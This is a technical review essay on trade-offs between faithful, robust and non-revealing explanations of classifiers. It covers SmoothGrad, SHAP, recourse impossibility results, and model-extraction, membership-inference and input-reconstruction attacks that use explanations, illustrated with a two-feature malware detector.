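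SmoothGrad averages the gradients of f over noisy copies of the input x, which gives the exact gradient of a different function, the averaged score E f(x + z). The smoothed explanation is therefore faithful to a classifier with that score, but it can be unfaithful to f, which is what the vendor deployed. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) identify the same problem for image networks in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, where methods such as Grad-CAM smooth the explanation by producing a surrogate model. They call the resulting distortion an "explanation gap" and measure it for different methods.

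It is less clear how quickly fidelity falls as smoothing increases. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, prove for a class of neural networks that the distance between SmoothGrad and the plain gradient is at most a constant times σ√m, where m is the number of input features. This upper bound doesn't prove that the distance grows, but it did grow in their experiments on standard image datasets. Smoothing also made the explanations more stable, meaning that they changed less when the network was retrained on different data. The paper states that this does not imply robustness to adversarial changes in the input, but a vendor that retrains its detector often might still value it. Ye and Farnia suggest high fidelity for debugging a wrong verdict and high stability for learning something general about the data.

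However, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that fidelity and robustness do not always conflict, and cites a proof that smoothing can increase fidelity under some assumptions. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing lowered both the infidelity of explanations and their sensitivity to small changes in the input, though more smoothing eventually hurt fidelity. This is compatible with Tan and Tian's result because the two measure fidelity against different references. Tadesse and colleagues note that Tan and Tian's measure reduces to gradient matching when the noise is normal and the distance is Euclidean, whereas other explanations can score better on infidelity. At A, smoothing moves the explanation from the gradient towards the equal split, which fits the wider neighbourhood better. Whether this counts as a loss of fidelity depends on what the vendor promised.

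### Choosing a point on the trade-off

With SmoothGrad, a vendor sets σ and takes whatever balance results. Tadesse and colleagues think this is a bad control. They report that changing the equivalent setting can alter fidelity and robustness in unintuitive ways, and that the result may not be the best available compromise. They propose choosing the explanations directly, by minimising a weighted sum of losses. With only fidelity and robustness in it, the sum is

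λF · Σ over x of ‖E(x) − ∇f(x)‖² + λR · Σ over pairs of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖² · S(x, x′)

The weight S(x, x′) is larger for more similar inputs. Their full version can also include simplicity and smoothness across features, and they observe that no explanation can maximise all four properties unless the function is linear.

With only files A and B, the pair counted once and S = 1, the minimum at λF = λR gives A the explanation (0.667, 0.333) and B the reverse. Each explanation has an error of 0.471, and the two are 0.471 apart. To bring them within 0.1 of each other, the vendor has to weight robustness about 6.6 times as heavily as fidelity, which raises each error to 0.657, the value given by the basic bound. The method doesn't remove the trade-off, but it lets someone choose a point on it deliberately and record the choice.

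It is less suitable against an adversary, because the robustness loss above is an average over pairs and an attacker looks for the worst pair. Tadesse and colleagues give a version that uses the largest difference, but only for when all the inputs to be explained are known in advance. A console gets its files one at a time, and some come from the attacker. For inputs that arrive one at a time, they show that the best explanation function is the solution of a Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical method for fitting a smooth function. The regression treats each gradient as a noisy observation of the explanation. It gives consistent answers as files arrive, but it still measures robustness as an average.

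Since people auditing a model and people predicting its behaviour do best with different explanations, the weights would presumably differ between screens.

### Advice on what to change

A software developer whose legitimate program keeps getting flagged wants to know what to change, and so does a malware author. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) ask whether an explanation can tell them this and also be robust.

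Their definitions are deliberately lenient, so an explainer that fails them would also fail stricter ones. The person can move the input by at most a distance δ, perhaps under further constraints, and is satisfied if the outcome reaches some threshold. An attribution is recourse sensitive if it points towards a satisfactory input whenever one is within reach. It can point towards any such input, and its length doesn't matter. If no satisfactory input is within reach, the attribution may be anything. Robustness here means only that the attribution is a continuous function of the input, with no set limit on how sharply it changes.

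The theorem is that, for some continuous model, no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. It holds when the person's satisfaction depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, some change of output would satisfy them but an unchanged output would not, and the permitted inputs include a line segment longer than δ.

Their illustration of the proof uses a model with one feature and the score f(x) = x². Suppose the person wants to raise the score by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. Moving right works from any x ≥ −0.75, because (x + 2)² − x² = 4x + 4. By symmetry, moving left works from any x ≤ 0.75. Below −0.75 only moving left works, so the attribution must be negative there, and above 0.75 it must be positive. If the attribution is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives the person no direction even though moving either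 way would work.

Every attribution method therefore fails to be continuous or fails to give recourse on some model. SmoothGrad gives 2x for this score, so it is continuous but gives no recourse at x = 0. Integrated Gradients is also continuous and fails to give recourse on simple functions. The nearest counterfactual explanation always gives recourse, so it must be discontinuous on some models. Fokkema and colleagues show this for a model whose preferred class lies outside a circle, where a tiny step near the centre can reverse the direction of the nearest way out. They also tried LIME, SHAP and gradient methods on a toy checker that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. For one rejected picture, every method produced a flat explanation, and following it would not have changed the outcome.

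The malware detector max(x1, x2), with an alarm above 0.95, has robust counterfactual explanations even though its gradient explanations are not robust. The nearest harmless file to both A and B is (0.95, 0.95), so the advice is to change the features by (−0.05, −0.04) for A and by (−0.04, −0.05) for B, which are almost the same. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the nearest counterfactual is continuous whenever the set of acceptable inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members. The harmless files here form a square, which is convex.

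Suppose the detector flags a file only if both signs are strong, with the score min(x1, x2), and the developer can change only one feature, by at most 0.045. At A, lowering x2 to 0.945 clears the file, but x1 can only be lowered to 0.955, which doesn't. At B, the reverse is true. Everywhere on the line between the two files, lowering at least one of the features works, and at the midpoint lowering either does. The advice has to switch from x2 to x1 along the way, and a continuous explanation must pass through zero to make that switch. The conflict can therefore arise with an ordinary detection rule, provided the developer's options are narrow.

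Fokkema and colleagues expect the problem in most non-trivial models. They doubt that one can dismiss it as rare, because even if the advice jumps at only a few points, every user near such a point can find a similar user who got very different advice. They suggest that an explanation could list several options instead of one, so that the developer of the flagged program reads "lower x1 or lower x2", or that it could use more abstract features in which the model is linear. If neither works, they would put recourse before robustness, because an explanation meant to help someone change an outcome is useless if it doesn't.

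The theorem is also less restrictive where features are discrete. If a detector's features are all yes-or-no facts about a file, there is no continuous line of permitted inputs, so continuity restricts nothing. The (D − s)/2 bound still applies to such a detector, because it needs only two files and a distance between them.

### Whether a robust classifier brings robust explanations with it

Smoothing an explanation leaves D unchanged and reduces fidelity. The alternative is to change the classifier so that D is small. Tan and Tian also prove that the robustness of a model determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model has robust explanations without smoothing.

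The two-feature classifier's score, max(x1, x2), equals x2 + max(0, x1 − x2), and max(0, ·) is the ReLU function found in many neural networks. Noppel and Wressnegger describe defences that replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation whose parameter β sets how closely it follows ReLU. With β = 10, the gradient becomes (0.525, 0.475) at A and (0.475, 0.525) at B. D falls from 1.414 to 0.071, and an explainer with s = 0.1 can show the true gradient of both files. Smoothing raises the score by at most 0.07, which matters only for files near the threshold.

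The explanations have drifted far from the old classifier's, but they lose no fidelity, because they are exactly true of the new one.

A robust model can still have unstable gradient explanations, though. The original max(x1, x2) is about as steady as a classifier can be, since changing every feature by at most ε changes the score by at most ε, but its gradient still flips. Keeping the gradient steady requires a limit on curvature, that is, on how fast the slopes change. SHAP values, by contrast, are steady whenever the scores are. If changing every feature by at most ε changes the score by at most Lε, and the background files stay fixed, then each term v(S) in the Shapley formula changes by at most Lε and each feature's credit by at most 2Lε. A steady verdict is a much weaker property than a steady score and doesn't guarantee steady SHAP values. The step classifier flags both A and B, but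 its SHAP values flip between them.

Most experiments have tested whether training a model to keep its verdicts under attack also makes its explanations more stable. Earlier work on images had found the two strongly correlated, and Yeh and colleagues found lower infidelity and lower sensitivity in a robust model of handwritten digits. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, dispute that the link is fundamental. They trained image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 dataset with TRADES, a form of plain adversarial training in which a parameter α sets how much weight robust verdicts get. They then attacked the explanations of 150 test images, trying to make each one match another image's explanation, and measured how far the result remained from that target.

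| α | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Distance from target before the attack | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.1% | 0.0% | 10.4 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 75.6% | 23.6% | 16.6 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 60.3% | 34.9% | 18.6 | 11.6 |

By Chen and colleagues' measure, a larger final distance means a more robust explanation, so adversarial training made the explanations more robust along with the verdicts. But the explanations of different images also started further apart on the adversarially trained models. The attack closed about 40% of the distance on the ordinary model and 36% to 38% on the adversarially trained ones, so the gain nearly disappears in relative terms. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the high starting distance.

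They then added a term to the training that changes how much an explanation moves under random noise. When they used it to make explanations steadier, the explanations became easier to manipulate, and accuracy under attack did not change. This is good evidence that one kind of robustness can change without the other, at least for these small images. It is also a reason to avoid testing explanations with random noise, because here they became more stable under noise but less robust to manipulation.

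For security data, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured both properties on four tabular datasets: one of phishing URLs and three of network traffic. They attacked random forests, which average many decision trees, and XGBoost, a popular kind of gradient-boosted tree model, allowing each feature to change by up to 0.3 standard deviations. One attack, ZOO, estimates slopes by trying small changes. Another, Square Attack, searches at random and keeps whatever hurts the classifier. For each they averaged the classifier's accuracy over ten sizes of change, and they summarised the movement of SHAP values in an Explainability Stability Index (ESI) between 0 and 1, where lower is supposed to be worse. These are the results for XGBoost, with the ESI computed from ZOO's changes:

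| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Average accuracy under ZOO | Average accuracy under Square Attack | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URLs | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.159 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 |

On the phishing and encrypted-traffic data, ZOO changed almost no verdicts but did change the SHAP values. Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that an attack too weak to fool the classifier can still mislead someone reading the explanation. The direction of this effect is credible because one would expect it from a model whose output changes in steps, but its size is unknown for several reasons.

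The index divides the movement at each size of change by the movement at the largest size, so it measures the shape of the curve and not its height. If explanations move at the smallest change and then stay put, they score equally badly whether they shifted slightly or reversed completely. The lowest score a rising curve can get on their grid of ten sizes is 0.056, which means that the movement reached its full extent, however small, at the smallest change tested. They acknowledge this problem, which reversed the ranking of the two model types on one dataset.

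ZOO was also a poor attack on XGBoost. It found slopes of zero almost everywhere, so its changes were effectively random noise, and the drift it caused is closer to instability than to manipulation. Square Attack did change the verdicts, but the explanations then had to change too, because SHAP values sum to the score. Neither attack tried to alter the explanation while keeping the verdict, and a prediction-preserving attacker who did so would probably achieve more. On the other hand, both attacks had more freedom than a real attacker, because they could change each feature independently, and some of the altered traffic records describe connections that no network could produce.

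The same paper comes close to directly testing the "free" reply. Rajhans and Khawarev retrained XGBoost on phishing data that included inputs altered by Square Attack. Its average accuracy under that attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its ordinary accuracy fell by 0.001. On the optimistic view, a classifier with much steadier verdicts should also have steadier SHAP values. Rajhans and Khawarev report the retrained model's accuracy under all three of their attacks on tree models, but not how far its explanations moved.

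## Leakage, and why fidelity feeds it

Explanations that are hard to manipulate can still leak information to people who only read them. A faithful explanation gives its reader information about the classifier that the verdict alone doesn't. Analysts want explanations for that reason, but an attacker with a licence for the same console gets that information too.

An attacker might want this information for four purposes. He may build a working copy of the classifier and test new malware on it offline, where the vendor can't see his attempts. He may find out whether a particular file was in the training data, which would show a malware author that the vendor already holds his sample. He may reconstruct somebody else's private input, such as the properties of a confidential file that set off an alarm at another company. Or he may learn how to change a malicious file so that the classifier lets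 it through.

Oksuz and colleagues compared 25 published attacks that use explanations but left out evasion. As a result, there is the least systematic evidence on leaks that help malware evade detection, which should worry a malware vendor most.

### What the explanation adds

An attack that succeeds with an explanation might have succeeded without it. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define the marginal leakage of an explanation as

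Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

Here A is the attacker, M measures his success, o is the classifier's ordinary output, e is the explanation, K is what he already knows and Q is the number of queries he may make. If he wants to copy the classifier, M could be surrogate agreement, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same verdict. If M measures an error, the sign flips.

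The formula works only if everything except e stays the same, but many studies also change the attacker's training method, choice of queries or the architecture of the copy. Oksuz and colleagues single out one cleaner comparison, on images, in which the attacker trained the copy with and without explanations under the same design. Explanations raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and 9.25 points on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

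They also distinguish five routes by which an attacker gets an explanation. The malware examples are illustrations.

| Route | How the attacker gets the explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target-released | The service returns it for an input he submits | A paying customer reads the console |
| Attacker-derived | He computes it himself, from the classifier's outputs or from his own copy | He runs LIME against the product |
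| Secondary disclosure | Someone else's explanation reaches him through sharing, interception or a breach | A victim posts a screenshot of an alert |
| Privileged access | He uses quantities available only during training or debugging | An insider at the vendor |
| Released global artifact | The vendor publishes a simplified model of the whole classifier | Anyone can study that model offline |

An attacker's ability to derive explanations himself limits how much the vendor's explanations can help him. If he can compute an explanation from scores with N extra queries, reading it on the console saves him only those N queries. For a gradient, N is about the number of features, because he can estimate each slope by changing one feature slightly and reading the new score.

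This limit applies only if he can read scores, and a console may hide scores but show explanations. A file's SHAP values sum to its score minus a base value that is the same for every file. A console that lists all of a file's SHAP values therefore reveals the file's score up to a constant, even if the vendor meant to show only verdicts.

### From a true explanation to a copy

The argument that faithful explanations help attackers copy a classifier has four premises:

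1. A faithful explanation contains a fact about the classifier, such as its slope at one file.
2. The attacker did not know that fact and could not easily get it from the verdict.
3. He can collect such facts for as many files as he needs.
4. Together, the facts rule out every classifier that behaves very differently from the real one.

If all four hold, he can build a working copy.

The link between fidelity and leakage is clearest for a linear score, f(x) = w · x + b. Its gradient is w at every input, so one exact gradient gives an attacker all the weights, and one score then gives b. From scores alone, the attacker would need d + 1 queries for d features. SHAP values reveal the weights almost as quickly. When missing features are filled in from background files, the SHAP value of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), where mᵢ is the average of feature i in those files. The attacker may not know mᵢ,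 but it cancels when one file's explanation is subtracted from another's, so two explanations give the weight of every feature in which the files differ.

Premise 4 needs an extra assumption when the score isn't linear. For example, the score might be max(x1, x2), with neighbouring files A = (1.00, 0.99) and B = (0.99, 1.00). The gradient (1, 0) and the score 1.00 at A show that the score equals x1 near A, and the same reasoning shows that it equals x2 near B. An attacker who assumes that the score consists of two linear pieces joined without a jump can then work out the whole classifier. The pieces can only meet where x1 = x2, and A lies on the side where x1 is larger, so the score must be the maximum. This takes two queries and a correct guess about the type of model. A robust explainer that showed (0.5, 0.5) for both files would have hidden both pieces from the attacker, but also from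 the analyst.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this idea to neural networks with one hidden layer of h units:

f(x) = Σ from i = 1 to h of wᵢ · max(Aᵢ · x, 0)

The function's gradient is constant except at one boundary per unit. Across the boundary of unit i, it changes by wᵢAᵢ or −wᵢAᵢ. The algorithm searches along a random line for these changes and recovers one unit's weights from each. It then uses another 2h scores to determine the signs.

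Milli and colleagues prove that if the vectors Aᵢ are linearly independent, this recovers the function exactly, with high probability, using on the order of h log h queries, regardless of the number of input features. Score queries alone would take on the order of d · h, because the network has about that many weights and each score is one number.

Their experiments used a simpler method, training a copy to match the gradients as well as the predictions. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only predictions. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of network took 100 gradient queries, compared with 10,000 prediction-only queries. For the larger VGG11 and ResNet-18 networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold, and they helped very little when the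 attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11.

Gradients reduce the number of queries needed more than the amount of data. One MNIST gradient has at least 784 numbers, so ten contain at least 7,840, compared with 10,000 in 1,000 predictions with ten class scores each. The saving in queries still matters because a vendor can count and limit them.

SmoothGrad worked practically as well for the attacker as raw gradients, even though Milli and colleagues chose the noise settings that gave the best-looking pictures. A vendor that smooths its explanations for robustness may therefore lose fidelity to the gradient without gaining secrecy.

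### Copying trees from counterfactuals

Gradients are no use against tree-based classifiers, whose scores change in steps. Counterfactual explanations work better because the nearest input with a different verdict lies right next to one of those steps.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, turn this into an exact attack. Their algorithm starts with the whole input space and asks for the nearest counterfactual to its centre. Wherever the counterfactual differs from the centre, its value marks a threshold in the model, and the algorithm cuts the space there. It repeats this in each part and stops when the part contains no counterfactual, which means every input in it gets the same verdict.

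With five queries, an attacker can build a copy of the two-feature detector, with its alarm above 0.95, that agrees with it on every possible file. The first query, from the centre (0.5, 0.5), returns the nearest flagged file, which lies just past x1 = 0.95 and gives the first cut. The second, in the strip beyond that cut, finds no harmless file there. The third, in the remaining part, finds the threshold x2 = 0.95, and the last two confirm that the two resulting parts each have a single label.

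Khouna and colleagues tested the attack on public tabular datasets about subjects such as income and credit. It recovered decision trees with orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier exact attack, which also needed the service to reveal which leaf each input reached. It also recovered random forests exactly, and its query count grew more slowly than the size of the forest.

Two obstacles keep this attack from threatening a commercial detector. The attacker must be able to ask for the nearest counterfactual *within a region he chooses*, and vendors have no reason to offer that in an ordinary console. The worst-case number of queries also grows roughly as (n/p)ᵖ for n thresholds spread over p features. With ten thresholds on each of 100 features, that is 10¹⁰⁰. The test datasets had between 5 and 43 features, and forests were tested only on the one with 5, while CrowdStrike's file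 classifier has thousands.

Attackers can settle for an approximate copy of the classifier, trained on the inputs and counterfactuals they have collected. Oksuz and colleagues cite one such attack whose copy matched the original's predictions about 93% of the time on Adult, a census dataset, after 1,000 queries. They also cite Kuppa and Le-Khac, who tested this kind of copying on boosted trees and neural networks with security data and found that it worked better than copying from predictions alone. Theirs is the only extraction study in the collection that uses security data.

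### Finding out what the classifier trained on

Training pushes the boundary between classes away from the training examples, so a neural network's score tends to be flat around an input it trained on. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) use this in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* to infer whether an input was in the training data. They compute the variance of the values in its gradient explanation and guess that it was if the variance is below a threshold. Half the inputs they tested were training examples, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

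| Data | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Did the attack beat guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 1.00 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 0.98 | 0.52 | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 0.97 | 0.29 | Ineffective |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.93 | 0.53 | Ineffective |
| Hospital (diabetes patients) | 0.64 | 0.61 | No |
| Adult (census records) | 0.85 | 0.85 | No |

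The attack fails on Hospital and Adult because those models barely overfit their training data. The survey *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names overfitting as a main cause of membership leakage. Overfitting isn't enough for the attack to succeed, however, because on the photographs the variance of the gradient differs so much from image to image that it hides the signal of membership.

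Even on Purchase and Texas, the explanation may leak nothing extra. When Shokri and colleagues gave the attacker the model's loss on each input, they found no evidence that the explanation added anything. An attacker needs the model's scores and the true label to compute the loss, so the explanation matters more if the service otherwise returns only a verdict.

LIME and SmoothGrad never helped the attacker beat guessing. The LIME test was small, and its result on the Purchase data is weak because the gradient attack also failed there at that size. On Texas, the gradient attack worked at the same size, but LIME still didn't help the attacker. Shokri and colleagues suggest that LIME and SmoothGrad don't leak what the model memorised because they query it on unnatural inputs, where its behaviour reveals little of that information. They regard this as arguably a major flaw, since a faithful explanation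 of a model that has memorised its training data should reflect the memorising.

Explanations that point to influential training examples reveal training data directly. Shokri and colleagues used them to reconstruct almost the entire training set for some high-dimensional data. A console that explains an alarm by showing similar known files is likely to be open to the same attack.

Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Please Tell Me More*, found stronger leakage on images by using the explanation to guide their attack. The attack alters the pixels that the explanation ranks as most important, then those it ranks as least important, and records how the model's confidence changes. Confidence in training images tends to fall faster when the important pixels are altered. They measured the share of training images the attack identified while wrongly flagging only one in 1,000 other images.

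On CIFAR-100, that share was 4.3% to 5.2%, depending on the explanation method, while the best earlier attack in the same setting, with the same resources but no explanations, managed 0.5%. This looks like a tenfold increase in leakage, but Liu and colleagues also ran their own attack with the explanations taken out, altering patches of similar pixels instead:

| Images | Without explanations | With explanations (seven methods) | Marginal leakage, in percentage points |
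|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3.9% | 4.3–5.2% | 0.4–1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6% | 1.0–1.3% | 0.4–0.7 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.5% | 1.8–2.2% | 1.3–1.7 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.6% | 0.6–1.4% | 0–0.8 |

Most of the gain on CIFAR-100 came from the better attack, while most of the gain on CINIC-10 came from the explanations. An attacker who derived explanations from his own imitation of the model identified only 2.2% to 3.7% of the CIFAR-100 training images, fewer than he would have identified without explanations.

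Liu and colleagues also report that the more accurate explanation methods leaked more, with SmoothGrad both the most accurate and the leakiest. This is not direct evidence that fidelity increases leakage, because their accuracy test removes pixels in order of importance and measures the model's performance, which is nearly what their attack does. A method that does well on the test will almost inevitably help the attack. SmoothGrad was also among the methods that leaked nothing in Shokri and colleagues' tests, which they attributed to its poor quality.

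Counterfactuals can also reveal membership, since the distance to the nearest counterfactual shows how far an input lies from the boundary. Attack results vary widely. Oksuz and colleagues cite an attack by Pawelczyk and co-authors that identified 5.13% of the training records in a credit dataset at a 1% false-alarm rate, but performed close to chance in several settings on Adult and diabetes data. They also report the baseline result of *Explanations Leak* (2026), where adding counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy on brainwave recordings from 58% to 77%.

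### Rebuilding somebody's input

An explanation of a customer's file can also expose the file. For a linear model with known weights and averages, the SHAP formula can be solved for each feature's value, xᵢ = mᵢ + φᵢ/wᵢ. In another study that Oksuz and colleagues cover, Toma and Kikuchi prove that exact Shapley values allow the inputs to a linear regression to be recovered exactly.

Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, attacked more complicated models on services from Google and Microsoft and a software package from IBM. Their attacker sends his own records to the service, collects the explanations and trains a small neural network to reconstruct a record from its explanation. He then applies the network to an explanation of someone else's record, obtained through secondary disclosure. With 100 queries, the reconstructed features were off by about 10%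 of their range on average.

A weaker attacker with no realistic records submits random ones. For each feature, he finds the random records whose Shapley value is close to the victim's and averages the feature's values in those records. In 100 queries he recovered at least 30% of the features, with an average error of 14%.

Luo and colleagues also give a formula that ties this to fidelity. If the Shapley values and the random error in computing them both follow normal distributions, the explanation of feature i carries on average

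½ · log₂(σₛ² / σ_ε²) bits

about the feature's value, where σₛ² is the variance of its Shapley values and σ_ε² is the variance of the error. An explanation with no information about the input would need σ_ε² = σₛ², which means that it would be nothing but noise. If the error makes up a quarter of the variance, the explanation carries 1 bit, and at 1% it carries 3.3. By this formula, each gain in accuracy is also a gain for the attacker.

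The experiments fit this, since the attacker best reconstructed the features that mattered most to the model. The amount leaked also depended on the kind of explanation. For a neural network on the Adult data, the attacker's average error was 0.077 using Shapley values, 0.153 using DeepLIFT (a method that compares a network's activations with those on a reference input) and 0.188 using LIME, compared with 0.193 for guessing by drawing random records from the real distribution.

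Drawing values at random is a weak baseline, because always guessing each feature's median would on average be at least as close. The marginal leakage from Shapley values is therefore probably smaller than the gap of 0.116. LIME may have leaked nothing, but Luo and colleagues designed their attack for Shapley values and say that other methods would need their own attacks.

For a malware detector, the reconstruction would give the attacker the file's feature values rather than the file itself. Revealing those values may be harmless if the program is common. For an intrusion detector, whose features describe a company's network traffic, the values could be most of what the attacker wanted to know.

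### Counting the bits

Some of these attacks need long lists of precise numbers, but a console can show much less. There are 1,000 · 999 · 998 · 997 · 996 ways to pick and order five features out of 1,000, so an attacker can extract at most log₂ of that number, or 49.8 bits, from one ordered top-five list. A full attribution with a 32-bit number for each feature can reveal up to 32,000 bits.

Such counts give a lower bound on the information an attacker needs to copy a model exactly. A network with 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden units, of the kind Milli and colleagues studied, has 100,100 weights. Storing them at 32 bits each takes about 3.2 million bits, which is slightly more than the attacker needs because different weights can give the same scores.

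| What the attacker reads for each query | Bits per query, at most | Queries needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 1 | 3.2 million |
| Verdict and ordered top five | 50.8 | 63,000 |
| 32-bit score | 32 | 100,100 |
| 32-bit score and full attribution | 32,032 | 100 |

When the explanation is cut to five names, copying the classifier exactly takes hundreds of times more work. But the cap covers only the names and their order. If the console also printed the length of each bar to full precision, the five numbers could add 160 bits. A precise score next to the list would carry nearly as much information as the list itself.

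A small leak can still do harm, because most attackers don't need 3.2 million bits. Learning whether a file was in the training data takes one bit. An attacker who wants to get past the detector may need only the name of one feature. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when any of 1,000 features is too high, and only one is too high in his file. Naming that feature takes 10 bits, and a faithful top-five list puts it first. From verdicts alone, he could find it in about 10 queries if he can neutralise half the features at a time, but he may need up to 999 if he can only change them one by one. His changes must leave the malware working, so he will often be closer to the second case.

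Luo and colleagues also tried shrinking their explanations. When they rounded each Shapley value to one of five levels, the attacker with realistic records did almost as well as before. With five levels, the explanation of a record with 14 features, like those in the Adult data, can carry at most 32.5 bits. When they released Shapley values for only the most important 20% of features, the attacker could no longer recover the rest, but the average error on that 20% was 0.082, against 0.091 across all features in the full release.

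The bits also accumulate, so an attacker who reads 10,000 top-five lists can collect almost 500,000 of them. Vendors can slow him down by adding noise to explanations or limiting queries, but how well these defences work depends on whether he knows about them.

### Faithful to what the attacker needs

A more faithful explanation does not always leak more. Khouna and colleagues found a counterexample when they compared two sources of counterfactuals for the older attacks that train an approximate copy. One source always returned the nearest counterfactual, and the other, a heuristic called DiCE, often didn't. The copies trained on DiCE's output were better. Khouna and colleagues explain that DiCE's counterfactuals were more varied and did not all lie next to a boundary, which helps a learner that needs a broad picture of the model. Their exact attack, by contrast, depends on every counterfactual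 being the nearest one.

Other studies that Oksuz and colleagues compare contain similar exceptions. One attack that works well with raw gradients was less effective with SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, though both helped it on simpler images. Another, which uses LIME and SHAP to choose its next queries, copied a logistic regression on medical data in 100 queries, but pixel-by-pixel explanations of images did not give it enough information. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that leakage depends on whether the explanation preserves the quantity the attack uses.

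This qualification matters for the files A and B. The gradient (1, 0) at A is more useful than the equal split (0.5, 0.5) to someone copying the classifier, because it gives one of the two pieces exactly. But it misleads someone trying to evade the classifier, because lowering x1 alone leaves the alarm on. The equal split describes the neighbourhood more faithfully and would lead them to lower both features, which works. A vendor could therefore protect against one of these attackers by choosing which kind of fidelity to offer, but that would help the other.

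It can't protect against evaders this way if the explanation is meant to say what would make a file harmless, because the same advice helps both the developer of a wrongly flagged program and the author of a correctly flagged one.

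## Is it proved that all three cannot be had at once?

A vendor that promises faithful, robust and non-revealing explanations must keep three numbers small: φ, the largest error of its explanations against the reference it has named; s, the furthest an explanation moves when an adversary changes the input by at most ε; and ℓ, the marginal leakage. The strong claim is that no explainer for any classifier can keep all three small.

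Taken literally, the strong claim that all three cannot be had at once is false. Suppose a vendor publishes a linear detector, weights included. Its gradient is the list of weights, so a console that displays the gradient has φ = 0. The weights are the same for every file, so s = 0. An attacker who has already downloaded them learns nothing from the console, so ℓ = 0. People who make the claim mean a classifier that the attacker doesn't already know, and usually one with a more complicated score. The claim therefore depends on the classifier and on the attacker's knowledge, and a proof would have to specify both.

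There seems to be no published proof that explanations cannot be faithful, robust and non-revealing at once. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews the conflicts among fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty estimates, but only in pairs. *Analyzing the Interplay Between Privacy, Explainability, and Fairness in Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Ezzeddine, 2026) studies a different trio and describes the trade-offs as empirical. The theorem of Fokkema and colleagues covers recourse and robustness but not leakage.

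The lack of a three-way theorem matters less where two of the demands already conflict, because that conflict rules out meeting all three. For the score max(x1, x2) with the gradient as the reference, the bound (D − s)/2 forces a robust explanation to have a large error at file A = (1.00, 0.99) or file B = (0.99, 1.00), however much it reveals. A three-way theorem would add something only where each pair of demands is compatible.

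### Theorems about simplicity

Two recent impossibility results resemble the missing proof that explanations cannot be faithful, robust and non-revealing at once. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler program g that imitates the model f, and measures the complexity of each by the length of the shortest program that computes it. He proves that if g is simpler than f by more than a fixed constant, the two differ on at least one input. If g matched f everywhere, g's shortest program would also compute f, so f would be no more complex than g. Rao concludes that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error at once.

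*The Explainability Trilemma*, a blog post about Rao's paper, notes that the unavoidable disagreement might lie on inputs that never occur in practice, unless an adversary deliberately steers inputs there. Malware authors would do this.

Rao's theorem concerns neither robustness nor leakage. For the two-feature classifier, "The score is the larger of x1 and x2" is a short and perfectly faithful explanation, so simplicity and fidelity don't conflict. The explanation is also the same for every file, so no adversary can change it. But it gives away the whole classifier, because an explanation that is perfectly faithful in Rao's sense is equivalent to a stolen copy.

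His result on local explanations, the kind that consoles show, is less convincing. For a small neighbourhood, the explanation in the proof is a constant function that repeats the score. For a wider one, the proof relies on a program that returns the right value for each small region without storing those values, and it's unclear how the program could do that.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things can't hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can compute the model's output probabilities from it to any precision, and they use shortness as a necessary condition for interpretability. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is

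average of −log Q(y | x) + average length of the explanation ≥ average complexity of y given x

Here Q(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the correct output y, and the complexity of y given x is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The right-hand side can be large when y is a long piece of text, but a tiny program can print "malicious" or "harmless", so for those outputs it never exceeds a small constant and the inequality imposes almost no constraint. For a single file, the model's probability that the file is malicious, written out in full, counts as a completely faithful explanation. Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations, which are what vendors offer, to future work.

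### Giving up fidelity

A console that displays (0.5, 0.5) for every file and every classifier is perfectly robust, because an adversary cannot change the display by altering the file. It also reveals nothing about the model, its training data or anyone's input. Robustness and secrecy are therefore compatible, but in this example the explanation has nothing to do with the classifier.

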